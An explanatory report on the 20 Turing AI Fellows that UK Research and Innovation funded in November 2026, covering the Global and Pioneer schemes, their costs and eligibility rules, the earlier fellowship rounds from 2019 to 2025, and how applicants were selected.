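# The 20 Turing AI Fellows funded by UK Research and Innovation in November 2026

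## What UKRI announced on 16 November 2026

On 16 November 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research, named 20 new Turing AI Fellows. UKRI said the government was supporting them with more than £39 million. The Turing AI Fellowships are government grants that pay for leading researchers to work on artificial intelligence (AI) at UK universities and research institutes. They began in 2019 and are named after Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science.

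The 20 fellows are funded through two new schemes. Three hold Turing AI Global Fellowships, which go to AI researchers who move to the UK from abroad. The other 17 hold Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships (Pioneer Fellowships), which go to established researchers in other fields who want to build AI into their work. UKRI's stated aims are to attract world-class AI researchers to the UK and to enable leading experts from other disciplines to make discoveries with AI.

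UKRI had expected to make up to 12 awards under *Turing AI pioneer interdisciplinary fellowships (invite only)*, the call for full applications to the Pioneer scheme, and up to five under *Turing AI Global Fellowships*, the equivalent call for researchers abroad. It instead funded 17 Pioneer Fellows and three Global Fellows. Most of the awards are therefore meant to spread AI through other disciplines, and a few to recruit researchers from abroad.

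Pioneer projects had to start on 1 October 2026, about six weeks before the announcement, and Global Fellows have until 1 February 2027 to start theirs. UKRI and the universities were therefore describing plans when they wrote in November about better therapies or safer reactors.

### The fellows

The table below lists six of the 20 fellows. Two Oxford academics won awards, according to the University of Oxford's *New Turing AI Fellows will help strengthen the UK's AI capability* (2026), but the table includes only one of them, Jocelyn Monroe.

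| Fellow | Host | Scheme | Field and subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiago Sogo Bezerra | King's College London | Probably Pioneer | Neutrino physics, with uses in monitoring nuclear reactors |
| Roisin Buckley | University of Glasgow | Pioneer | Underground and seabed conditions, for energy and infrastructure projects |
| Neil Cummins | London School of Economics and Political Science | Probably Pioneer | Economic history, from handwritten wills |
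| Michael Tadao Inouye | University of Cambridge | Probably Pioneer | Medical research with large-scale health data |
| Jocelyn Monroe | University of Oxford | Probably Pioneer | Particle physics: dark matter and the detection of very rare events |
| Jonathan Phillips | University of Exeter | Probably Pioneer | Experimental biology and protein design |

Downie (2026), in *University Of Glasgow Researcher Awarded Prestigious UKRI AI Fellowship*, reported that Buckley holds a Pioneer Fellowship, so that entry is certain. The entries for the other five are inferred because each of them starts from a problem in physics, biology, medicine or history, whereas Global Fellowships go to AI specialists who had lived outside the UK for at least 24 months before they applied. If the inference is right, all three Global Fellows are among the 14 missing names.

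Monroe's case is the least clear. *Professor Monroe awarded Turing AI fellowship* (Indaco, 2026) places Monroe in Oxford's Department of Physics, which fits the Pioneer scheme. But UKRI describes the project as a way to develop more trustworthy AI through the search for dark matter, which sounds like research on AI itself.

### Core and applied AI research

Core AI research produces new AI techniques, models or theory, while applied AI research uses existing methods on problems in other fields. UKRI does not award Global Fellowships to projects that apply existing methods without adding to them.

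The project of Michael Bronstein of Oxford, an earlier Turing AI Fellow, is an example of core research. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Professors awarded prestigious UKRI Turing AI World-Leading Fellowships* describes its goal as a new mathematical framework, inspired by physics, for machine learning on graphs. A graph is a set of points joined by links, such as the atoms of a molecule and the bonds between them. Bronstein's group planned to try the methods on drug and food design, but the framework is the main product, and other researchers whose data forms graphs could use it.

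Cummins's project is closer to the applied end. Cummins plans to use AI to open up more than a million handwritten wills, and the product will be knowledge of how people lived and worked over several centuries. The project could succeed completely and leave AI methods as they were. (It might also require new ones, if existing software reads old handwriting badly.)

Many projects fall between these two. UKRI also counts a project that begins with another discipline's problem as core research if the work advances AI as well. Monroe's project could meet that condition and still be a Pioneer Fellowship, because the Pioneer scheme restricts applicants by background and does not require new AI methods. It excludes people with a background in core AI research. UKRI's example is someone who has spent most of a career developing frontier AI models, the most advanced of their time. A physicist may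 invent a new learning algorithm during the fellowship.

The eligibility rule on applicants' backgrounds is not entirely clear. In a Q&A for applicants, UKRI (2025) wrote that people could apply if they did not come from a core AI discipline "and/or" lacked extensive experience of developing frontier algorithms. The "or" would allow a machine-learning researcher who had never developed frontier algorithms to apply. The later call seems to exclude such a researcher, because it lists belonging to a core AI discipline as sufficient grounds for exclusion.

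By the end of their awards, UKRI expects Pioneer Fellows to be able to lead a team that applies AI well in their own field, but not to be leading AI experts. Each must work with an established AI specialist, whom UKRI calls the AI collaborator. In the announcement, UKRI promised both to advance core AI research and to speed up the adoption of AI across disciplines. The promise about core research depends chiefly on the three fellows who are not Pioneer Fellows. Contributions to AI methods from the 17 Pioneer Fellows would be welcome, but their scheme does not depend on them.

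### Who funds and runs the awards

UKRI distributes government research money through nine bodies, most of them research councils that each cover a group of disciplines, such as medicine or the arts and humanities. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) runs both of the new fellowship schemes. It runs the Pioneer scheme on behalf of all of UKRI, which is why an economic historian can apply to an engineering council.

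The government department above UKRI appears to have changed during 2026. In February it was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which presented UKRI's first AI strategy to the public in *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. EPSRC told Pioneer applicants that it would share their applications with that department so that officials could take part in the assessment. Ministers then reorganised Whitehall. By 11 November there was a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which published *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* jointly with the Cabinet Office, a release about public investment in a maker of AI chips.

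The new department probably oversees UKRI, given its name and science remit. The government still has a science minister, Chris McDonald, who launched a set of UKRI healthcare projects, according to Innovate UK's *New technology to spot illness years earlier gets UKRI backing*. The Cabinet Office is leading the chip investment, which suggests that some AI policy is now handled separately from research funding.

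### What a fellowship pays for

A research fellowship supports a named person, whereas an ordinary research grant supports a project. The fellowship mainly pays for the person's time, freeing them from much of the teaching and administration of an academic post. The fellow's employer, a university or institute known as the host organisation, receives the money. EPSRC expects the new fellows to spend at least half of their working time on the fellowship. The award is personal, so a Pioneer Fellow's AI collaborator cannot take it over if the fellow leaves.

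The grant covers part or all of the fellow's salary and the pay of a small team, typically postdoctoral researchers (people who have finished a doctorate and work on fixed-term contracts) and technicians. It also covers travel, training and equipment, including single items costing up to £400,000. Fellows can also ask for time on the government's AI supercomputers. Pioneer Fellows may not spend the grant on doctoral students, but Global Fellows may fund up to three in exceptional cases.

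UKRI works out its payments from the full economic cost of a project. This is everything the project costs the host, including a share of overheads such as buildings and central administration that no single project causes on its own. UKRI usually pays 80% of it and the host finds the remaining 20%. For a Pioneer Fellowship the full economic cost can reach £2,187,500, so the most that UKRI pays is

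0.8 × £2,187,500 = £1,750,000,

which leaves £437,500 for the host.

The £4.5 million limit for a Global Fellowship applies to EPSRC's contribution, so the full economic cost can be higher. Without doctoral students, it could reach £5.625 million, of which EPSRC would pay 80%. The published limits for the two schemes are therefore on different bases. The maximum public contribution is £1.75 million for a Pioneer Fellow and £4.5 million for a Global Fellow, about two and a half times as much. For Global Fellowships, EPSRC pays the full cost of doctoral students and of a separate award for visas and moving house. It expects this award to stay within £40,000 per fellow and does not count it towards the £4.5 million.

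Under these rules, the public contribution would be £43.25 million if all 20 fellows received the maximum (17 × £1.75 million plus 3 × £4.5 million). The announced figure of just over £39 million is about nine-tenths of that, so the typical award is probably close to the maximum. UKRI describes the £39 million as government funding, so the hosts' share should be additional. The full cost of the research would then be about £49 million, or a little less if the Global Fellows take on students whom EPSRC funds in full.

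### Turing AI Fellows and Turing Fellows

A Turing AI Fellow holds a large research grant. The title is easy to confuse with Turing Fellow, which the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, gives to researchers at universities and other institutes. The University of Westminster's *Dr Manuel Corpas announced as 2024 Turing Fellow* (2024) describes the Turing Fellow title as a recognition of expertise and counts 51 new holders that year. Turing Fellows join the Institute's research community and, according to Cardiff University's *Cardiff secures three Turing Fellowships*, help with its work on skills and public engagement. Universities sometimes report the two kinds of fellow together. In Queen Mary University of London's *EECS lecturer Dr Haim Dubossarsky has joined The Alan Turing Institute*, a list of new and renewed Turing Fellows also includes Maria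 Liakata, who held a Turing AI Fellowship.

The Alan Turing Institute delivered the first Turing AI Fellowships in 2019, according to the UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, before UKRI announced later rounds. UKRI plans, subject to renewal, for the Institute to run events that bring the new fellows together. The fellows must take part in these events and may use the Institute's offices, but they need not work at the Institute or on its research.

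That separation may suit both sides, because the Institute has narrowed its work. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called on it to focus on defence, national security and sovereign capability. It then closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta*. The same article covers another fellowship at the Institute, which places AI experts in public services with $1 million from the technology company Meta and is unconnected to the 20 awards announced in November.

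### The awards in the Industrial Strategy

UKRI pays for both schemes from its IS8 AI Priority Programme. "IS8" refers to the eight sectors that the government's 2025 Industrial Strategy targets for growth, and AI belongs to the digital and technology sector. In February 2026 UKRI committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years, its biggest single area of investment for 2026 to 2030, and promised more routes into AI research through doctorates and fellowships, as set out in Innovate UK's *UKRI AI strategy makes bold choices where UK can lead the world*.

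The fellowships are older than that strategy. The UK government announced an expanded Pioneer scheme in 2025 in response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of recommendations on how the country should build and use AI. When UKRI published its strategy on 19 February 2026, Pioneer applicants had five days left to submit full proposals.

Industrial policy shaped what UKRI asked for. UKRI particularly welcomed Pioneer proposals that served the Industrial Strategy or fell within engineering biology, frontier physics, materials science, medical research or quantum technology, but it kept the competition open to every discipline. Bezerra, Monroe, Phillips and Inouye all work in or near those fields, and Buckley's work on offshore energy has an obvious industrial use. UKRI also funded at least one project from another discipline, Cummins's work on wills.

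Charlotte Deane, who heads EPSRC and is responsible for UKRI's AI programme, said the fellowships would give researchers the freedom and support to "push the boundaries of AI itself" and to apply it in new ways across disciplines. She presented them as part of a long-term commitment to AI, meant to build the expertise the UK needs to stay at the forefront and to turn advances in AI into knowledge, better lives and economic growth. She gave no target or date for these aims. The fellows must report on their progress every six months, and UKRI plans to evaluate each scheme at the end.

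## The earlier Turing AI Fellowships, 2019 to 2025

Between 2019 and 2024 the government and its research funders awarded 30 Turing AI Fellowships, mostly to researchers who already specialised in AI. Ministers had created the programme because technology companies and foreign universities were hiring AI specialists away from British universities. In 2025 the government added the aim of helping leading researchers in other fields learn to use AI.

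### Origins in the AI sector deal

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, an AI executive, proposed the Turing AI Fellowships in a review of the British AI industry that they led for the UK government in 2017. They proposed an international programme in partnership with the Alan Turing Institute. They also wanted a dedicated fund for finding and recruiting the best people, and for the UK to be open to every eligible expert from abroad.

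*Big tech firms' AI hiring frenzy leads to brain drain* (Sample, 2017) reported that academics already feared hiring by companies such as Google would leave too few talented scientists to teach the next generation. The Telegraph tried to measure the losses by surveying 150 people who had taken postgraduate degrees or held research posts at Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial, UCL and Oxford Brookes. According to ITPro's *Britain's tech talent is facing an AI brain drain*, about a third of the specialists who had left were working for Silicon Valley companies and more than a tenth had gone to North American universities. Only one in seven of those surveyed had joined a British start-up. The survey is weak evidence about the whole country because it covered only five universities, all in the south of England, but its results are consistent with the academics' concerns.

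The UK government took up the proposal in its 2018 *AI Sector Deal*, an agreement with industry and universities worth up to £950 million. In it, ministers warned that other countries could cause a "brain drain from the UK" if the government did not act. They also worried about training. One university had told them it turned away 13 viable candidates for every place on its master's course. A fellowship could help with both problems, because a senior researcher who stays at a university also trains students and junior staff.

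Ministers planned an initial group of ten fellows and wanted it to include people already working in the UK as well as newcomers. To make recruitment from abroad easier, they doubled exceptional talent visas to 2,000 a year and allowed leading scientists on that route to apply for settlement after three years.

In November 2018, Flood put the budget at £50 million in *Government pumps £50m into AI recruitment*. The UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* and UKRI both give £46 million. Flood also called the posts "Turing Fellowships", an early case of confusion with the Alan Turing Institute's own fellowship title.

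### Thirty fellows in five rounds

| Round | Fellows | Public money | Intended recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing AI Fellowships, 2019 | 5 | About £8 million (estimate) | AI researchers from a range of disciplines |
| Acceleration Fellowships, November 2020 | 15 | £20 million | Mid-career researchers of high potential |
| World-Leading Researcher Fellowships, 2021 | 5 | £18 million | Researchers with an international reputation |
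| World-Leading Researcher Fellowships, October 2023 | 2 | Part of a later £20 million commitment | As in 2021 |
| World-Leading Researcher Fellowships, October 2024 | 3 | £15 million | As in 2021 |

The rounds funded 30 fellows in total (5 + 15 + 5 + 2 + 3), which matches the number of names on the list the UK government published in February 2025. The estimate for 2019 is the £46 million minus the funding for the 2020 and 2021 rounds. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, later announced a further £20 million to double the number of World-Leading Researcher Fellows from five to ten, and the 2023 and 2024 rounds added the other five.

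The Alan Turing Institute ran the first round. Its five fellows were Tim Dodwell at Exeter, Yarin Gal at Oxford, Neil Lawrence at Cambridge, Maria Liakata at Queen Mary University of London and Anna Scaife at Manchester. Gal worked on making AI safer and more robust through public challenges in Bayesian deep learning, a family of methods for estimating how uncertain a neural network's answers are. Liakata studied how people's language changes over time, with mental health as one application. Some projects started from another field's problems. Scaife's was about discovery in very large astronomical datasets, and Dodwell's was about virtual testing for manufacturers.

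UKRI took over for the second round, the Acceleration Fellowships, which were meant to bring 15 mid-career researchers to a world-leading position within five years. The average award was about £1.3 million. UKRI reported that companies and other partners had promised more than £10 million in additional cash and in-kind support. A separate mathematical sciences programme contributed another £2.3 million because some proposals focused on fundamental mathematics.

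The 15 projects had little in common beyond AI. Antonio Hurtado at Strathclyde set out to build very fast, low-energy hardware that processes information with light, in a way inspired by networks of neurons. Per Kristian Lehre at Birmingham wanted to work out mathematically when people can rely on co-evolutionary algorithms, which search for good solutions by making candidates compete, much as predators and prey do. Aldo Faisal at Imperial College London planned to apply reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions lead to good outcomes, to hospital records. The system would recommend drugs and doses and explain its recommendations, and doctors would make the final decision.

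The World-Leading Fellowships were larger because UKRI expected each fellow to establish a centre of excellence as well as lead a research programme. The first five holders were Zoubin Ghahramani at Cambridge, Samuel Kaski at Manchester, Mirella Lapata at Edinburgh, and Philip Torr and Michael Wooldridge at Oxford. UKRI gave them between £2.6 million and £4.4 million each.

It also announced £15.7 million from 39 partners, including IBM, AstraZeneca and Facebook, but the contributions UKRI listed for each fellow total only about £14 million. Wooldridge's project may explain part of the gap. UKRI named five industrial partners for it in one place, but elsewhere listed only two of them, with contributions totalling £60,000.

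In 2023 UKRI added Michael Bronstein, whose work on graphs is described above, and Alison Noble, who studies how people and AI can work together on ultrasound scans. Both are at Oxford, which hosted four of the ten World-Leading Fellows. The three fellows of 2024 were Subramanian Ramamoorthy at Edinburgh, Stefanos Zafeiriou at Imperial and Steve Benford at Nottingham. Ramamoorthy is developing robots that individual users can teach, for tasks such as personal care. Zafeiriou wants AI to handle data of any shape, from proteins to climate records. Benford is making robotic artworks with artists to explore how AI might cope with ambiguity. Their awards averaged £5 million.

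The two 2026 schemes offer awards similar in size to the earlier ones. A Pioneer Fellow can receive somewhat more than the average Acceleration Fellow did, over a shorter period. The £4.5 million limit for a Global Fellow is between the average World-Leading awards of 2021 and 2024.

### What became of the fellows

Ghahramani was already a senior director at Google when he won his fellowship in 2021, and had previously been chief scientist at Uber. UKRI let him keep the Google post while holding the fellowship. He planned to develop machine-learning systems that adapt better to new data and report when they cannot reach a correct conclusion. He also hoped to improve the simulators that engineers use for complex systems such as electricity grids.

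In February 2025 the government still listed Ghahramani at Cambridge. The programme was meant to stop companies from hiring academics away from universities, and his arrangement was a compromise, since Cambridge kept part of his time when it might otherwise have lost him altogether. It is harder to establish what his fellowship produced. When UKRI described the achievements of earlier fellows in October 2024, it mentioned the other four from his round but not him.

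When he took up the fellowship, Kaski was research director of a health technology institute in Manchester and director of the Finnish Centre for Artificial Intelligence. He chose to work on the problem that AI systems need an exact goal before they can help. In drug design, for example, software can generate candidate molecules if a chemist can specify exactly what makes a molecule good. Chemists often cannot do this at the start of a project, and if the specification is slightly wrong, the software will find useless molecules that satisfy it. Kaski wanted AI to help researchers while their goals were still taking shape, by working with them to design experiments, interpret the results and decide what to measure next.

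His award was the largest of the five, at £4.4 million, and his partners promised another £6.4 million. According to UKRI's *World-leading researchers named as Turing AI fellows*, by October 2024 he had set up the Centre for AI Fundamentals at Manchester and the city's unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI laboratories. UKRI expects World-Leading Fellows to have moved towards other sources of funding by the end of their awards, so it will become clearer whether the centre can last once the fellowship money stops.

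By October 2024, Lapata had also established a new institution at her university, the Generative AI Laboratory at Edinburgh. She had set out to build neural networks from specialised components that together could reason over text and images and explain their conclusions. Existing systems tended to fail on data unlike their training data because they had learned superficial associations instead of causes. She and Kaski were both still at their universities in February 2025.

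Wooldridge worked on agent-based models, which simulate markets or supply chains as many independent decision-makers. His team had already used them to study "flash crashes", sudden collapses in global markets, and he wanted to make it possible to check the models' predictions. Torr set out to make neural networks harder to fool. UKRI's account of their fellowships mentions Wooldridge's 2023 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures and Torr's contribution to a United Nations consultation on governing AI. Both are useful public work, but neither shows whether the models became more reliable or the networks more robust. The account is also a funder's publicity for its own programme, so it probably favours things that are easy to describe.

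The evidence on whether fellows stayed is better. By February 2025, five of the 15 Acceleration Fellows had left the universities where they won their awards in 2020, all for other universities in the UK. Christopher Yau, who was trying to predict how cancers develop, moved from Manchester to Oxford. Jeff Dalton, who works on conversational assistants, moved from Glasgow to Edinburgh. He had said in the UK government's *£20 million boost for world class AI research* that the award was key to building a world-leading group in Scotland, and he remained there. Yulan He left Warwick and Ivan Tyukin left Leicester, both for King's College London, according to the UK government's log of changes to the list.

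Damien Coyle, the only fellow in Northern Ireland, had moved from Ulster University to the University of Bath by 2025. At Ulster, he was developing wearable devices that read brain signals so that people who cannot move or speak after an injury could communicate. He was also leading a trial with 17 hospitals on assessing consciousness in patients with severe brain injuries.

The February 2025 list of the 30 fellows shows none at a university outside the UK. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of success than it seems. The grant goes to a British host, so a fellow who wanted to emigrate would have a strong financial reason to wait until it ended. The list also gives only university posts, so it does not show that Ghahramani worked for Google. Most of the awards whose length is known ran for five years, so the first fellows' awards ended around 2024 and the Acceleration Fellows'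 from late 2025. Where the fellows work after their awards end will be better evidence of retention than where they worked during them.

### From one kind of award to two

With the first awards running out, the UK government had to decide whether to replace them. In January 2025 it published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 50 recommendations it had commissioned from Matt Clifford, chair of the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Clifford argued that the country needed tens of thousands more AI professionals within five years and a bigger share of the world's top 1,000 AI researchers. He wrote that such people are few and that the countries that attract them will have an outsized role in the future of AI.

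Clifford's proposals on talent included measuring the skills gap accurately and recruiting more women, who make up 22% of the AI and data science workforce. To attract the best people in the field, he wanted a government headhunting team that could match those of leading AI companies, and easier visas for graduates of universities such as the Indian Institutes of Technology. He also proposed a scholarship to rival the Rhodes, starting with 100 students.

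Clifford proposed that the government create 15 Turing AI Pioneer Fellowships for specialists in other sectors who wanted deep technical skills in AI. He also proposed that it fund 25 more Acceleration and World-Leading Fellowships over three years, to keep the number of fellows steady as existing awards ended. He therefore meant the Pioneer awards to add to the programme for AI specialists.

He treated AI in science separately, mainly as an opportunity for investment. He recommended a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to back companies and research at the frontier, and singled out AI for science as especially promising because the UK had both the talent and valuable public data. He cited AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, as an example of what was possible. By one estimate, it has saved 400 million years of researchers' time.

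Ministers replied on the same day in the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). They agreed to expand the fellowships and set autumn 2026 for delivery, but did not commit to Clifford's numbers. They also agreed to the scholarships and the headhunting team. They only partly agreed on visas for graduates, saying that other routes into the country were already open. Times Higher Education's *‘Rhodes Scholarships for AI’ backed under UK action plan* (2025) accurately but incompletely described the response as a pledge to fund more Turing fellowships.

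The Pioneer scheme came first. In June 2025 the UK government set aside £25.2 million for it, according to *Top talent backed with master's funding*, which described the intended fellows as established professionals from "any part of science, humanities, academia, or industry". Each would work on a specific problem in their own field with help from AI mentors. When applications opened on 22 July, UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships* (2025) offered £22 million from seven research councils. It was aimed at established researchers, so Clifford's "specialists in other sectors" had in practice become mainly academics.

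The UK government published a fuller argument for such awards in its *AI for Science Strategy* on 20 November 2025, five weeks after the deadline for outline applications to the Pioneer scheme. The strategy clearly grew out of the Action Plan, and ministers promised up to £137 million for it, but they described the Pioneer scheme as already launched.

They argued that research communities need entirely new skills to adapt to AI, and that fellowships can help "upskill communities from within" by giving them highly skilled people. AlphaFold helps explain why knowledge of a field matters. DeepMind trained it on data from the Protein Data Bank, where biologists had deposited 172,816 experimentally determined structures by 2020, all in standard formats. Ministers wrote that materials science and neuroscience have no AlphaFold because they have no equivalent collection of data. Deciding which data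 such a collection should hold takes people who know the science.

The strategy also covers the Encode fellowships, which ARIA and the investment firm Pillar VC run to place AI specialists in scientific laboratories. Unlike Pioneer Fellows, who have to learn enough AI to be useful, Encode fellows have to learn enough biology or physics. Ministers backed both routes and said UKRI would aim to increase the number of interdisciplinary fellowships, which may be one reason UKRI funded more Pioneer Fellows than it had planned. Their five priority areas match the fields that UKRI particularly welcomed in Pioneer proposals, except that the strategy lists fusion energy instead of the broader "frontier physics".

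The government turned towards recruiting AI specialists from abroad. In their January 2026 progress update on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, ministers said they had met 38 of the 50 commitments. They also said they were doubling the resources of a taskforce that helps leading researchers move to the UK, and promised to refund visa fees for some academics. The update's section on talent does not mention the Turing AI Fellowships, although UKRI's Global Fellowships follow the same approach.

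There were reasons to think recruiting from abroad might work. *The AI brain drain* (Kiorri, 2026) listed the UK, the US and the Gulf states as the main destinations for AI experts leaving the European Union. Meanwhile, competing with companies for people already in Britain had become much more expensive. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* on Schneier on Security, while a Global Fellow's £4.5 million has to support a whole team for up to five years.

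UKRI has funded 17 Pioneer Fellows, two more than Clifford proposed, but only three of the 25 further awards he wanted for AI specialists, if the Global Fellowships count towards that total. His three-year period runs until early 2028, so more may follow. For now, the eligibility rules of both schemes exclude AI specialists who have been working at British universities, the researchers ministers had feared losing in 2018.

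## The two competitions of 2025 and 2026

UKRI chose the fellows through two competitions. In the Global competition, universities looked for candidates abroad and could each nominate up to two. In the Pioneer competition, researchers sent in a short outline, and UKRI invited those with successful outlines to write a full proposal. The Pioneer competition opened in July 2025, about four months before the Global one, and UKRI scheduled interviews for both for June 2026.

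### Who could apply from abroad

UKRI accepted Global applications only from people who had been based outside the UK for at least the previous 24 months, so universities could not use the scheme to keep their own professors or hire from British rivals. Nationality did not matter, and a British researcher who had moved to California in 2022 could apply. Applications closed in March 2026, so someone who had left the UK in the summer of 2024 was ineligible. A foreign researcher who had lived in London for part of the previous 24 months was also ineligible.

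By the time the grant begins, a Global Fellow must be a UK resident and hold an academic post at the host organisation, as a lecturer or the equivalent. Fellows may keep a second job, as Zoubin Ghahramani did at Google in an earlier round. But the fellowship has to be their main research focus and take at least half of their working time, a minimum that UKRI set partly to match the requirements of the Global Talent visa. Fellows who work part time can spread the award over up to ten years, but a full-time academic who spends half the week on it is limited to five.

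UKRI wanted people who either lead AI research internationally or show outstanding potential to shape it. It also looked for experience of leading research programmes and managing teams, and for a high or rising international standing. Few people two years out of a doctorate have that experience and standing. A senior scientist in a company might, and UKRI encouraged applications from industry, government and charities.

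The research had to advance AI itself, so the competition also excluded experts who only used existing AI. A climate scientist who used existing models to produce excellent forecasts would not have met this requirement.

### Which universities could host them

UKRI also required a candidate's host university to show at least £25 million of AI research funding that was live when the university submitted its evidence. Grants from UKRI had to be competitive awards, which excluded infrastructure money, such as funding for a supercomputer, and funds that UKRI distributes by formula. Money from other sources had to be cash. The university had to be the lead institution on each grant, and most of the grant had to pay for developing new AI methods. A university could therefore fall short even if hundreds of its scientists used AI.

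UKRI justified the threshold by saying that the fellows would need support, both for ambitious research and for settling in the UK. This is reasonable, because someone who arrives from abroad and has to build a group quickly will find it easier with good colleagues and technical staff nearby. But the threshold also directs new AI money to places that already have plenty, and it excludes a small university with one outstanding AI group. Earlier Turing AI Fellowships count towards the £25 million, which further favours universities that have already won them. A single award of about £5 million, the average in the 2024 round, would meet a fifth of the threshold. The Pioneer scheme had no such threshold.

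UKRI said it limited each host to two applications because of the amount of money available and to reduce the burden on the research community. The limit also made universities responsible for the first round of selection, since a university with five good candidates had to turn three away. Researchers abroad could not apply without a host.

Universities set their own internal deadlines and requirements. The University of Cambridge's *EPSRC Turing AI Global Fellowships* set an internal deadline of 12 January 2026. The University of Glasgow gave candidates until 16 January and considered only those endorsed by one of its Schools. At Edinburgh, physicists interested in the scheme had to submit a CV by 14 January, with up to 500 words on what the work would achieve and a case for why they were the right person to do it.

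Manchester advertised more widely. In *UKRI is inviting AI researchers to the UK*, a message to the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) mailing list, it invited readers to come forward or encourage people they knew to do so. Manchester's deadline was 6 February, which left a successful candidate five weeks to finish a full application.

All four deadlines came after 9 January, when universities had to send EPSRC their evidence of eligibility. That submission included a statement on how they were selecting candidates inclusively, so these universities described a process they had not yet completed. UKRI wanted the statements to learn how hosts choose people and did not use them to judge applications.

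The host also had to offer more support than a standard fellowship, such as access to special facilities, equipment or partnerships. Panel members could consider this support when making their decisions. UKRI said this was consistent with its usual policy on matched funding, under which panels must not reward universities for adding their own money. The distinction is subtle, since the universities with the most impressive facilities are usually the richest.

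### From application to interview

The table shows the timetable that UKRI set for the two competitions.

| Date | Global Fellowships | Pioneer Fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2025 | | Outline stage opens |
| Mid-October 2025 | | Outline stage closes |
| 7 November 2025 | UKRI publishes the call | |
| 18 November 2025 | Applications open | |
| 9 January 2026 | Hosts submit evidence of eligibility | |
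| 24 February 2026 | | Full applications close |
| 12 March 2026 | Applications close | |
| Late April 2026 | Applicants answer assessors' comments | |
| May 2026 | Panel recommends a shortlist | |
| June 2026 | Interviews, 15 to 26 June | Interviews, week of 8 June |
| 31 August 2026 | Fellows request computing time | |
| 1 October 2026 | | Projects start |
| 16 November 2026 | UKRI announces the fellows | UKRI announces the fellows |
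| 1 February 2027 | Latest start date | |

The same kind of panel judged Global applications at each stage, without a separate round of outside reviewers. Its members first read the applications independently, and UKRI normally rejected those that drew too little support. The other applicants had ten working days to answer comments and questions. The panel then met to recommend a shortlist, giving more weight to the research. A second panel, which gave more weight to the person, interviewed the shortlisted candidates by video, ranked them and made a recommendation to EPSRC.

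The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology helped decide who reached the interviews, and some of its civil servants sat on the UKRI board that ratified the final decisions. When drawing up the shortlist, UKRI put quality first but could also consider government priorities and the balance of its existing research.

UKRI promised interviewed candidates an answer within four weeks, so by late July. A winner then had about six months to leave a job, obtain a visa and move house, possibly with a family, before the final start date of 1 February 2027, the latest UKRI would allow. The separate grant for moving costs could begin before the fellowship, but the timetable would still be hard for anyone with a long notice period or a group of students to look after.

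Under both schemes, UKRI will also not extend a grant if the fellow takes a long time to appoint staff. An applicant who expected to need six months to hire a postdoctoral researcher could therefore ask for only 54 months of that person's salary instead of 60 for a Global project, or 30 months instead of 36 for a Pioneer project.

Neither competition let assessors use generative AI to write their assessments, because doing so could expose confidential ideas. UKRI told assessors on the Pioneer scheme not to use it even to correct their spelling. Applicants could use it with caution.

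### Who could become a Pioneer Fellow

Pioneer applicants had to be established researchers without a background in core AI. UKRI set no fixed test of seniority, such as a number of years since the doctorate, so applicants argued their own case. They could cite a large grant, a research programme they had led or an independent group they ran. The seniority requirement probably excluded most postdoctoral researchers, who work in someone else's group. It suits the scheme's purpose, because UKRI wanted fellows who could persuade the rest of their discipline to use AI, and senior researchers are better placed to do that.

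At the outline stage, applicants needed an AI collaborator who had helped them check that their idea was realistic. Those UKRI invited to continue then designed the full programme with that person and described it in up to seven pages. They could not turn it into a different project, and UKRI did not expect the scope to change much. The cost to EPSRC could rise by no more than 10%.

Applicants had to show that AI would allow work in their field that was otherwise impossible, or would greatly speed work up. They also had to choose a problem that others recognised as urgent or valuable, and to involve likely users of the results, such as companies, charities or public bodies. UKRI suggested an outside advisory board as a way to involve them. It also asked for plans flexible enough to change as the fellow learned more, which is sensible for someone planning three years of work with AI while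 still learning it.

### Learning AI from a collaborator

The AI collaborator is the main source of technical help that UKRI prescribes. UKRI expects the collaborator to support the fellow's development and work on the research throughout the fellowship, but not to lead the research or charge much time to the grant. A collaborator outside the UK normally receives no money from the grant. UKRI wants both sides to benefit, and the collaborator presumably gains an interesting problem, unusual data and joint papers.

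This may be the weakest part of the scheme. AI specialists are in great demand, and one who has agreed to help for little pay may have less time in the second year than in the first. UKRI did ask applicants to justify how much support they planned, and reviewers could object if it looked too small. It also told universities to help applicants find a suitable person.

Each Pioneer Fellow should also have at least one mentor at the host organisation, who helps with leadership and project management. The fellow is responsible for the rest of the training. Applicants had to plan how they would learn technical AI skills and others such as communication and entrepreneurship, but UKRI prescribed no course. That makes sense because the fellows, who include a particle physicist and an economic historian, need to learn different things. The lack of a set course will also make it harder to judge at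 the end whether they have learned enough.

Fellows may start by spending less than half of their working time on the fellowship, as long as they reach half within six months. Someone with lectures to give in the autumn of 2026 could therefore start on 1 October and hand over the teaching afterwards.

### How UKRI chose among the Pioneers

Expert reviewers assessed the full applications separately, and UKRI rejected those with weak reviews. The remaining applicants had 14 days to reply to their reviews. A panel then interviewed shortlisted applicants and recommended whom to fund. Its criteria included the quality of the research plan, the applicant's ability to carry it out, career development, and advocacy, meaning how the applicant would promote AI in their discipline.

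UKRI could choose a good enough application over one the panel had ranked higher, to balance the range of subjects or serve government priorities, so the 17 winners are not necessarily the 17 the panel ranked highest.

Those priorities included the five fields that UKRI had singled out, from engineering biology to quantum technology. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had chosen them because each contained a problem well suited to AI, and because it expected progress to come soon and have large effects. It also looked for existing British strengths and links to the government's wider aims. These criteria are reasonable for picking likely successes, but they favour fields where AI already looks promising over those where nobody has tried it.

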